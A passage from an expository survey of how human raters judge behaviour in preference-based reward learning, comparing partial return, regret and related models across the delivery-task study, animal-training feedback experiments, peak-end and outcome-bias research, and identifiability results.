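Raters who followed partial return faithfully would have left exactly the same gap in the first-stage data, so this collapse is not evidence about how people judge. In simulations, Knox and colleagues gave each learner answers from an artificial rater that followed that learner's own assumption, and the regret learner still did better at every dataset size. The same cause probably explains part of its success with human answers, so we can't credit its whole advantage in the table to regret being closer to how people judge. The correlations and the losses are better evidence of what raters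 respond to.

### How much one small map can show

The study depended on teaching people the reward, but this may also have influenced the result. The raters had just spent time driving the van to its destination for profit. Someone who has practised reaching a goal will probably notice whether another driver is getting closer to it. A contractor who reads two sentences about a robot and then sees a one-second clip has had no such practice, and may pay more attention to what happens in the clip. The teaching could also have had the opposite effect, since people who have memorised a price list may add up prices more readily. We cannot tell from the study which effect is larger, because every rater had the same lesson.

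The exclusions raise a similar doubt, because the researchers removed nearly two thirds of the raters, mostly for not understanding the rules well enough. People have to understand the task to judge how promising a position is, so the 50 who remained were the most capable of judging by value. The researchers also set the quiz's pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores. Excluding people who preferred hitting a sheep seems less worrying for the comparison. Partial return and regret both count a collision as a disaster, so removing those answers should help both models.

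The raters may instead have liked to see the van move towards the destination, without estimating value at all. These explanations are hard to tell apart on this map, because the best plan from every cell is to go to the destination and most of the cost comes from the distance. A rater who simply preferred progress would therefore produce much the same correlation with change in state value. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need segments in which the van gets closer to its destination on the map but ends up in a worse position, for example at the end of a blind alley.

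This may not matter much for a learning system, as long as progress and value rise and fall together, but it matters more for what we can conclude about people. Knox and colleagues calculated every state value under optimal driving, but their raters could have had an ordinary driver in mind, or no driver at all. In the corridor, the expert's values and the coin-tosser's rank the three walks in the same order, and something similar may be true of many pairs on the delivery map.

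Partial return still does not fully describe how the raters judged segments. They preferred segments that showed progress, which was not part of the reward they had learned. Someone who only added up the dollars in each segment would not have shown this preference.

### Later tests

The later human evidence comes from an overlapping team. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly tested whether training, extra information or a different question could change how people judge. Their control groups, whom they did not try to influence, are useful here.

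The data from the largest control group are probably largely those of the 2022 study, filtered slightly differently, so it would be a mistake to count them as a replication. The group had 50 people after exclusions, with 1,418 answers in a first stage and 375 in a second. The recruitment, pay, selection of pairs and number of second-stage answers all closely match the 2022 study.

The other control groups are new but small, with nine or ten people each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, another online service, and asked, "Which path do you prefer?" This is more neutral than the largest control group's question, "Which shows better behavior?", which could have nudged people towards judging the quality of the driving. The researchers report that the control groups still naturally tended to follow regret.

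One of these groups judged a different task, in which a spaceship must reach Earth on a grid with new rewards. Regret described this group's answers better than partial return described the answers of people trained specifically to use partial return. So the 2022 result does not seem to depend on the delivery map or the wording of the question, but it may still depend on a grid, a visible goal and raters who have learned the reward. As before, many people failed the checks (9 of 19 in one control group and 11 of 20 in another).

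These groups can't separate regret from bootstrapped return either. In the new delivery experiments, the two segments in a pair always started from the same cell, so the value of the starting cell cancels out. They do confirm that people care where a segment ends.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran an experiment involving chance, using the tunnels from the previous section. With ten raters per group, it is too small to establish how much people allow for luck. The researchers left bootstrapped return to future work. They also mention a rival model by Kim and colleagues (2023), in which people add up rewards that can depend on earlier events and give some moments more weight than others. Neither this study nor the 2022 one compares that model with regret on the same human answers.

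More recent papers have mostly built on the 2022 result without testing it again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses simulated raters who compare whole trajectories by total reward, so there is no end value to add. The paper acknowledges that this makes it harder for a learner to work out which part of a long trajectory led to the preference. *SP3O* cites the same result to support its own score but adds no human answers.

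As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the delivery study with people. Even a small new experiment could be useful. Pairs like A and C, which have different starting points but the same partial return, would show how much the starting point matters to each rater. With enough answers per person, the experiment would also show whether the weight of one half holds for individual raters or only on average.

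## How people praise, blame and remember episodes

Nearly all the human evidence so far comes from one group of researchers and a few small maps. But people also judge behaviour without comparing pairs of clips, such as when they praise and scold a dog while training it, or look back on a medical procedure and say how bad it was. If they look past immediate reward in these settings too, the result of the delivery-task study is less likely to be specific to its map.

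### Praise and scolding during training

Thirteen years before the delivery-task study, its first author co-wrote *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which presented TAMER, a learning method based on the idea that a person's feedback on an action already takes its future consequences into account. In TAMER, a person watches a machine act and sends it positive or negative signals. The method learns to predict the signal for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction, rather than treating the signals as rewards and training the machine to collect as many as possible. It plans no more than one step ahead, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

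This only makes sense if the trainer has already looked ahead. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) argues that a person watching a machine has a model of where its behaviour leads, so the feedback contains information about whether that behaviour is good in the long term. In the corridor, a trainer who thinks this way might give a walker at cell 2 a signal of −5 for stepping left and −3 for stepping right, which are the optimal action values. A learner that picks the higher number will walk to the goal. A trainer who reports only the reward gives −1 for either step, so the learner cannot tell which is better. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) found the same weakness on a 10-by-10 grid, where TAMER did poorly with plain reward feedback while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm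 coped.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that someone can teach a backflip this way without being able to do one, but that they have to work out which actions deserve credit and are responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

TAMER's reading of the signal is an assumption about trainers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the part of it that says feedback for an action depends only on the action and the situation. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. There were three kinds of dog. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Each trainer learned which kind of dog they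 had and saw examples of its behaviour.

The training lasted three episodes. In the first two, the dog behaved according to its type. In the third, every dog took the detour. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for the harshest punishment, and 50, for the largest reward. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third episode, when every trainer saw the same step from the same cell.

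| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of the bad dog tended to reward the detour, while trainers in the other two groups tended to punish it. A plain sum of rewards cannot explain this difference, because the reward for a given step does not depend on the dog's past. Regret cannot explain it either, because under regret the detour is the same mistake in all three groups and never deserves a reward.

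MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy. Suppose the three routes are worth −10, −6 and −4 to the trainer, and treat the choice of route as a single action. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −2 for the good dog. This correctly predicts the feedback for the bad dog. But the alright dog should have received neither praise nor blame for doing what it always did, and its trainers clearly punished it, perhaps because they had hoped that two rounds of feedback would change its behaviour. The study is therefore better evidence that people reward improvement than that they calculate an advantage.

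The distinction matters to a machine. In the corridor, the coin-tosser's advantage of +9 for a right step from cell 4 would shrink to 0 as the walker learned to step right every time, so a trainer who went by advantage would gradually stop praising the step. TAMER would take the fading praise as a sign that the step was getting worse, and might abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues report such a case of unlearning in their robot experiments. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

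$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction to move those numbers to make the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop giving feedback once the machine behaves well. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

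### Rewards that work as messages

A person who gives a dog a biscuit may intend it as something for the dog to collect or as a way of telling the dog that it did the right thing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed experiments to find out which of these people intend. The test depends on loops that a learner can repeat for a net gain. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. The feedback clearly means "go right", but a learner that wants to collect as much of it as possible will step right and left forever, gaining half a point per round trip, and never finish.

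A virtual dog had to cross a garden of nine tiles and enter a house by following a path along two sides of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step, and responded to each with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Ho and colleagues then looked for round trips that would leave a dog better off. To judge the longer trips, which included some punishment, they used people's own answers about whether a dog would accept, say, two scoldings in exchange for three praises. By this measure, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one round trip that left the dog better off.

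In a second experiment, 36 of 40 people given only physical rewards and punishments created loops, as did 35 of 40 given only spoken ones. This addresses the concern that a scale containing both could confuse people, since a shock is an incentive and a scolding is a message.

People also kept the loops going when they had reason to remove them. Ho and colleagues had 540 people use feedback to train learners, shown as dogs in two experiments and as a child in another. Some learners treated the feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted, and others tried to maximise it. Trainers taught both kinds to stay on the path, but generally only the first kind also learned to go into the house. The others walked back and forth collecting praise. Their trainers expected a bonus if the learner did well, yet they did not respond by praising steps along the path any less. *Punishment is Organized around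 Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar attitude to punishment. People expect a harmless punishment that communicates the message to work as well as a harmful one.

These results count strongly against treating feedback as a reward to add up, but they less clearly support the view that people look ahead. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one, so they must have considered where each step led. But sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Most of these sixteen had mentioned the house when asked what they were teaching, so they had not simply misunderstood. They seem to have judged each step by whether the dog was allowed to be there, which is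 much closer to reward than to value.

The typical trainer did not give exact advantages either, because those cannot produce a profitable loop unless the task itself contains one. For the coin-tosser in the corridor, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 has an advantage of +7 and the step back has one of −9. The total, −2, is only the penalty for taking two steps. Ho and colleagues' trainers praised correct steps too much, or punished the way back too little, to match exact advantages. In an experiment with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, praise faded, as advantage predicts, but was still positive after seven days of perfect behaviour.

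Comparisons between clips of equal length would hide this generosity, just as they hid the penalty for an extra move in the delivery task. It shows only when an agent acts to maximise the feedback, so loops are also a useful test for learned reward functions.

### Remembered pain

Trainers have a reason to think about the future because they want to change what happens next. Someone who looks back on a finished episode has no such reason and could simply add up its moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this an "appealingly simple model" and note that it obeys the logically compelling rule that adding moments of misery should make the overall experience worse.

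Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested the rule with cold water. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but, for most of them, distinctly less painful. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one.

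During the trials, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. To check that the dial had not influenced the result, the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

The explanation proposed by Kahneman and colleagues, now known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last one. Discomfort reached about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by about 2.7 in the long one. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the worst moment, the rule gives 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. The rule also fits the choices of the eleven students who had felt little or no relief as the water warmed. They split almost evenly, with six choosing the short trial.

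The students judged fairly well, on average, which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice, a pattern known as duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice as a mistake because they doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water.

People judge other people's pain in much the same way, which makes the finding more relevant to raters. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read a series of another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole experience had been. They thought 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series adds five minutes of discomfort to the first. Doctors and nurses who judged their patients' discomfort during colonoscopies also based their judgements on the worst and last moments and ignored how long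 the procedure lasted.

The students' choice of the long trial is not further evidence for value, although both value and the peak-end rule give special weight to the end. A rater who uses value cares about the last state because of what will follow it, and nothing relevant followed either trial, since the student took the hand out and dried it. The two trials also started in the same way and involved no chance, so all four scores favour the short trial, contrary to the students' choice.

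The corridor also separates the two ideas. Every step there costs 1, so the worst moment and the last moment are equally bad in every walk. A rater who followed the peak-end rule would have no preference between walking towards the goal and walking away from it. The rule does not easily explain the delivery-task results either, because the cost of the van's last move reveals little about how far it still has to go. The two ideas are harder to separate if the viewer feels dread. Someone who watches a car race towards a wall may already be alarmed when the clip stops, and that alarm reflects a forecast of what comes next.

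A learner that assumes partial return would infer from the cold-water choices that the last 30 seconds of cold water in the long trial have a positive reward, because the long trial contains the whole of the short one and most people still prefer it. If 69 per cent prefer it, the inferred reward for those 30 seconds totals about 0.8, and a machine trained on that reward would keep the hand in the water.

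### Good decisions with bad results

To judge by regret in the strict sense, a rater must ignore luck and assess only the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied whether people can do this. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated "the quality of thinking that went into" each one on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, an operation could relieve a patient's chest pain and add five years to his life, but 8 per cent of such patients died from it. The students rated the surgeon's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

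Judging by outcomes is often sensible, because a bad result may mean the decision-maker overlooked something. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving their readers all the probabilities the decision-maker knew. Doctors might still know more than a short description can convey, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. In one, a man can take 200 dollars for certain or spin a fair roulette wheel for an 80 per cent chance of 300, and he will find out the result of the spin either way. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The table compares their ratings with two of the scores, counting the money won as the reward.

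| Decision and result | Partial return | Regret | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles and wins 300 | 300 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Gambles and wins nothing | 0 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Takes 200; the gamble would have lost | 200 | 40 | 15.1 |
| Takes 200; the gamble would have won | 200 | 40 | 9.3 |

(The gamble is worth 240 on average, so refusing it gives up 40.)

The first two ratings differ by 14 points, but they would be the same if people judged only the decision. This is evidence against regret proper. Partial return also fails to match the ratings. It ranks the man who won 300 highest, but the students rated him below the man who settled for 200. A dislike of risk could explain the students' ranking, but not why the spin of the wheel changed the ratings.

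The last two rows are the hardest to explain with any of the four scores. The man made the same choice and received the same 200 dollars in both rows, so his partial return, bootstrapped return and both kinds of regret are also unchanged. Yet the students thought better of him when the gamble he had refused would have lost. They were comparing what he got with what he would have got on that particular spin, and none of the four scores includes that comparison.

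People seem to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the first experiment whether outcomes should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias, and one was unsure. In nearly half of the matched pairs of medical cases, the participants gave the same rating to the success and the failure. Some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger.

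The finding came from only twenty students, but it has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered online study of 692 people. The original experiment had everyone rate both versions of a case, but theirs did not. They also asked how responsible the decision-maker was and whether others would have chosen the same way.

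Raters who watch the delivery van use its tunnels are in the same position as Baron and Hershey's students. If the van takes a sensible tunnel and comes out in front of a sheep, a rater will probably mark the driver down, even if they know the odds and agree that it was bad luck.

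## What each kind of comparison reveals about the goal

None of the four scores fully describes how people judge behaviour. But if raters could learn to judge perfectly by any one of them, a designer would want the score that lets a learner infer the most about the goal from the raters' answers. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that this score is regret.

### Identifiability

Knox and colleagues use an idealised case to define when a preference model is *identifiable*. A rater follows the model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of a fixed length infinitely often. A learner who knows the model but not the rater's reward function finds a reward function and a discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss on all these answers. The model is identifiable if, for any task and any segment length, every such best fit has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward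 function and discount factor.

The learner can get the reward values wrong as long as they lead to the right behaviour. Doubling every reward in the corridor would not change the best route, so a learner that ended up with doubled rewards would still meet the definition. The definition also assumes an unlimited supply of answers, so if a preference model fails under these conditions, more data can't fix it. To prove a failure, it is enough to find two reward functions that produce the same answers but have different optimal policies.

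### Why regret passes

The proof builds on the fact that a segment's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise.

Unlimited answers show how often the rater prefers each segment to every other. The true reward function reproduces these frequencies exactly, so any reward function that fits equally well must reproduce them too. The frequencies also rank the segments by regret, since a segment the rater picks more than half the time has less regret than the other, and an even split means their regret is equal. The learned reward function and the true one therefore rank all segments the same way, including which segments tie for first.

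Those top segments are exactly the ones that contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, because a segment can start with that action and continue optimally. The learner can therefore identify the optimal actions in every state, and these determine the optimal policies.

The corridor has ten steps, two from each of cells 0 to 4. The five steps to the right each have a regret of 0. The steps to the left each have a regret of 2, except for the one from cell 0, which leaves the walker in place and has a regret of 1. A rater who compares single steps by regret ranks the five rightward steps joint first, which shows the learner the way to the goal. A rater who compares them by partial return calls all 45 pairs a tie.

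The proof uses only how the segments rank by regret, so it holds for any rater who prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time. This covers both a rater who never makes mistakes and one who follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What the proof takes for granted

Nobody can collect exhaustive data for a realistic task, or even for the small delivery map. A real learner has to generalise from a tiny sample, and the theorem does not cover how well it will generalise.

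The rater also has to recognise optimal action. If a rater wrongly believes the corridor has a second way to the goal on the left, they will rank highest the segments that would be best in that imagined corridor. A learner that takes these answers at face value will misjudge the goal. A later section discusses how much of the goal it could still recover.

Finally, the learner has to compute regret, which is much harder than adding up rewards because it depends on the optimal value of each state. In principle, the learner has to solve the whole task again every time it adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They prepare a library of policies and record how much of each reward feature, such as coins or collisions, each policy accumulates on average from each state. The value of a policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts,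 and the best policy in the library is used in place of the optimal one. To keep the test fair, they removed every policy that was already optimal for the true reward. The method was still slower than learning with partial return, and its loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best result from the whole run instead of the last one.

### A gamble that rankings cannot settle

Partial return fails the definition in several ways. In the simplest case, an agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so the agent should gamble. The table shows how raters who never make mistakes would rank the three possible clips.

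| Score | Win pays 9 (safe option is best) | Win pays 11 (gamble is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Deterministic regret | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Regret | Safe, then win and loss tied | Win and loss tied, then safe |

A learner that sees only the rankings by partial return cannot learn whether to gamble. Knox and colleagues point out that deterministic regret has the same weakness when a task involves chance. Bootstrapped return also has this weakness, because nothing follows any of the three results, so the end values are all zero.

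They trace the problem to a distinction from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Ranking outcomes reveals only their order, which is called an *ordinal* utility. To learn how much better one outcome is than another, we have to ask about lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. If a person is indifferent between 0 for certain and an even chance of −10 or some prize, the prize must be as far above 0 for them as −10 is below it. Enough choices of this kind give a *cardinal* utility, which is fixed except for its zero point and unit. A rater who goes by regret judges the decision to gamble rather than its result, and so is comparing lotteries.

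Unfortunately, this is the kind of judgement that Baron and Hershey's students found difficult even when they knew the odds.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds a similar gap when people compare answers to prompts. Suppose one policy answers the first of two prompts better, and another answers the second better. Which policy is better overall depends on the size of each difference, which a ranking of the answers doesn't show. The paper proves that no method can always pick the better policy from such rankings. It proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better answer, which reveals the sizes.

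### How mistakes reveal sizes

The Bradley–Terry formula offers another way out. Solving it for the difference between two scores gives

$$u(\sigma_1)-u(\sigma_2)=\log\frac{P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)}{1-P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)}$$

If a rater follows this formula, the learner can work out how far apart two segments are from how often the rater picks the worse one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than noiseless ones, since the choices of a rater who never errs don't reveal how large the difference is.

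This helps with the gamble in principle, but it can take many answers. A rater who goes by partial return would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons if the reward for winning is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. Smaller rewards make the difference easier to see. If every reward were a tenth as large, the win would beat the safe option 71 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, and the safe option would beat the loss 73 per cent of the time in both. The gamble is worth taking if the win beats the safe option more often than the safe option beats the loss. Even with these smaller rewards, the learner would need several thousand answers to each question to be reasonably sure.

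The method also depends on people making a particular kind of mistake, one that becomes less likely as the gap between the options grows. Suppose a rater slips on a tenth of all pairs, however large the gap. The rater then chooses the win over the safe option 90 per cent of the time whether the win pays 9 or 11, so the choices carry no information about the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise lack the helpful property, and Knox and colleagues call reliance on it "an undesirable crutch". Regret doesn't need it, because its ranking already separates the two gambles.

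### Short clips from long tasks

Rankings by partial return can mislead a learner even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once through a door that costs 3, or take a hallway that needs two steps. Each hallway step costs 1 in one version of the task and 2 in another. The hallway costs 2 in total in the first version, which makes it better than the door, but 4 in the second, which makes it worse. A rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers any hallway step to the door in both versions, because a one-step clip doesn't show the cost of the whole route. Knox and colleagues show that choosing a longer fixed clip length doesn't solve this, because there is always a task with a longer detour.

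A more common failure occurs when the clips being compared have the same number of moves. Adding a constant to every reward then leaves the answers unchanged, which is why partial return did so badly on the first-stage delivery data. In the corridor, rewards of −1 and +1 per step therefore produce identical answers, even though the walker should hurry to the goal in the first case and avoid it forever in the second. Noisy answers don't distinguish the two rewards either, because the probability of each answer is the same under both.

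The constant is harmless if every run of the task is the same length, because every policy then gains the same amount. It matters in any task that can end early, including most tasks that end on success.

Engineers usually set the constant by convention, such as by normalising the learned reward. Knox and colleagues complain that papers seldom discuss what such a convention implies about the goal. Shifting the average reward to zero in the corridor, for example, would make every step worth 0 and every policy equally good. Another remedy, which the next section describes, is to set any reward received after the task ends to zero.

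Regret depends on the constant. With a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, a walker who never reaches the goal collects a discounted total of 10. Stepping into the goal from cell 4 earns 1 and ends the task, so that step has a regret of 9. A rater who judges by regret would rank it last, but would rank it joint first if the reward were −1 per step.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or take nothing now and 8 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 7.2 and the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth 4 and the agent should take the 5. A one-step clip contains no delay, so its partial return is its reward, and a rater who compares such clips by partial return gives the same answers whatever the factor. A rater who judges by regret prefers waiting in the first case and taking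 the 5 in the second, so the answers depend on the factor. For language models, whose segments are one step long, missing this information does no harm if the response ends the task, but it could matter if the conversation continues.

### What comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons by partial return determine the reward of every step that can actually occur. This seems to contradict all of the above, but their rater has more freedom and their learner has more information. The rater can compare segments of any length, including an empty one, whose partial return is 0. In the corridor, a rater would prefer a single step to the empty segment 27 per cent of the time if a step earns −1, and 73 per cent of the time if it earns +1, so these comparisons reveal the constant. The noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which settles the question about the gamble,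 and the learner knows the discount factor from the start.

The two results are therefore compatible. It is less clear how an engineer would show somebody an empty clip. Asking whether a step is better than nothing happening is close to asking for a rating.

With less freedom, something always stays open. One thing that often does is *potential shaping*. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with zero for terminal states, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

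$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. In the corridor, for example, it could add a bonus of 10 for entering cell 2 and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. A walker who starts elsewhere and reaches the goal leaves cell 2 as often as they enter it, so the change doesn't favour any route.

The table summarises the main results. Every row also leaves open the rewards of steps that can never occur.

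| What the learner knows | What stays open | Always enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing more | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | The unit and, in some tasks, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | No |
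| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least the unit and the same kind of shaping | No |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The unit and the same kind of shaping | Yes |
| The optimal advantage of every action | Any shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results | Yes |

The last row applies to regret. Skalse and colleagues don't analyse comparisons by regret, but a rater who made them with Bradley–Terry noise would reveal the optimal advantage of every action, because the best action in each state has a known advantage of 0. Regret therefore leaves more of the reward function undetermined than noisy partial return does when segments can have any length. This ambiguity doesn't affect the optimal policy as long as the task stays the same.

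A reward learned from a rater who goes by regret can be badly wrong if the odds change. Suppose the gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning 11, so it is worth 0.5 on average. The rater would give the same answers if losing were worth 2 and winning were worth −1, because the average is still 0.5. If a learner settles on those numbers and the chance of winning then drops to 30 per cent, the gamble is worth −3.7, but the learner values it at 1.1 and keeps gambling. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. (The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on the result.) A rater who made noisy comparisons of the outcomes themselves would have revealed the −10 and the 11 separately.

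*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still describes regret as having more desirable identifiability properties than partial return. That seems right if the learner will act in the environment where the raters watched it, but is less clear if it will act somewhere else.

### A test on 100 grids

To test learning from a limited number of answers, Knox and colleagues generated 100 variants of the delivery task. Each grid had between 15 and 150 cells, one destination, and random numbers of hazards, coins and roadblocks. The rewards also varied between grids. Each segment consisted of three random moves from a random starting cell. For each grid, one artificial rater judged pairs of segments by regret and another judged the same pairs by partial return. Each learner received answers from the rater that matched its assumption, so both had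 ideal raters. The table shows on how many grids each learner reached near-optimal driving, by the same standard as in the human study.

| Answers per grid | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

(The paper does not specify whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless answers, but regret did better at every size with both.)

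The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it cannot explain regret's lead with 10 or 30 answers. A likelier reason is that each answer based on regret contains more information. The value of a clip's first and last states depends on the rest of the map, so a judgement by regret gives the learner information about places the clip never shows. Regret's lead is statistically significant in all the comparisons with 10 answers or more, though with 1,000 or more it comes from five grids.

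Knox and colleagues varied the clip length from 1 to 20 moves on 30 of these grids. With noiseless answers, the partial-return learner improved markedly as the clips grew, and at 20 moves it did about as well as the regret learner, whose results hardly depended on length. This fits the hallway example, since a long enough clip includes all the reward lost on the detour.

Knox and colleagues tested the effect of chance separately, on small grids where some cells end the trip with an even chance of a win or a loss. With 3,000 answers per grid, the regret learner reached near-optimal driving every time. The partial-return learner did too when a win was worth 1 and a loss −50, and when a win was worth 100 and a loss −1. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, it failed on all ten grids, even with noisy answers. Gaps this large would almost never produce a mistaken answer, so the noise added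 no information. By that reasoning, it should also have failed with noisy answers when a win was worth 100 and a loss −1,000, but it succeeded on all ten grids. With noiseless answers, it failed on all ten.

Knox and colleagues also swapped the raters on the 100 deterministic grids, so that each learner received answers that broke its assumption, and both learners did worse. The learner that assumed partial return did better with answers based on regret than the learner that assumed regret did with answers based on partial return. This suggests that regret is the riskier assumption when it is wrong. Knox and colleagues are not worried by this, because people don't seem to judge by partial return. But the people in their study gave the start of a clip only about half the weight that regret requires, and the swap did not include a rater like that.

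## When advantage is learned and used as reward

If people judge more by regret than by partial return, most reward learning starts from a wrong assumption. Yet reward learning has taught robots, game-playing programs and language models a great deal. Knox and colleagues tried to explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (posted in 2023, published in 2024). They found that the wrong assumption usually does little harm to how an agent does a task but can distort its decision whether to finish.

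### One loss, two readings

Reward learning fits a number $g(s,a)$ to every step, so that the segment totals predict the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The data, loss and code are the same whether raters judge segments by partial return or by regret, but the meaning of $g$ differs. If they judge by partial return, the fitted $g$ is the reward. If they judge by regret, a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages, so the fitted $g$ is the optimal advantage function $A^{*}$.

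The difference is in how $g$ is used next. An engineer who assumes partial return takes $g$ to be a reward and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise its sum over the whole task.

In the corridor, a rater who judges by regret teaches the learner that a step right is worth 0 and a step left is worth −2, except from cell 0, where a step left is worth −1. The true reward is −1 for all ten steps, so the learned numbers are wrong as rewards for every step except the step left from cell 0.

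### Why exact advantage still works

Suppose for now that the learner recovers the optimal advantage exactly. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. When an agent receives these advantages as rewards, it never earns more than 0 on a step, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total. A policy that always takes a best action earns 0 at every step, so the optimal value of every state in this altered task is 0.

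The next state therefore adds nothing to an action value:

$$Q(s,a)=A^{*}(s,a)+\gamma\cdot 0=A^{*}(s,a)$$

The best actions in the altered task are the ones with the highest $A^{*}$, which were also the best actions in the original task, so the optimal policies stay the same. This holds for any discount factor, because $\gamma$ multiplies zero. It therefore no longer matters that the discount factor can't be inferred from comparisons of one-step clips by partial return, which was one of the problems in the previous section.

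The argument holds only if delay reduces the return. Suppose that reaching the goal in the corridor gave a reward of 1, every other step gave 0, and there was no discounting. The optimal value would be 1 in every cell, and a step left would not reduce it, so every step would have an advantage of 0. A walker could then wander forever without reaching the goal, and none of its steps would count as a mistake. Any discounting or penalty per step removes this exception.

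### Advantage as a shaped reward

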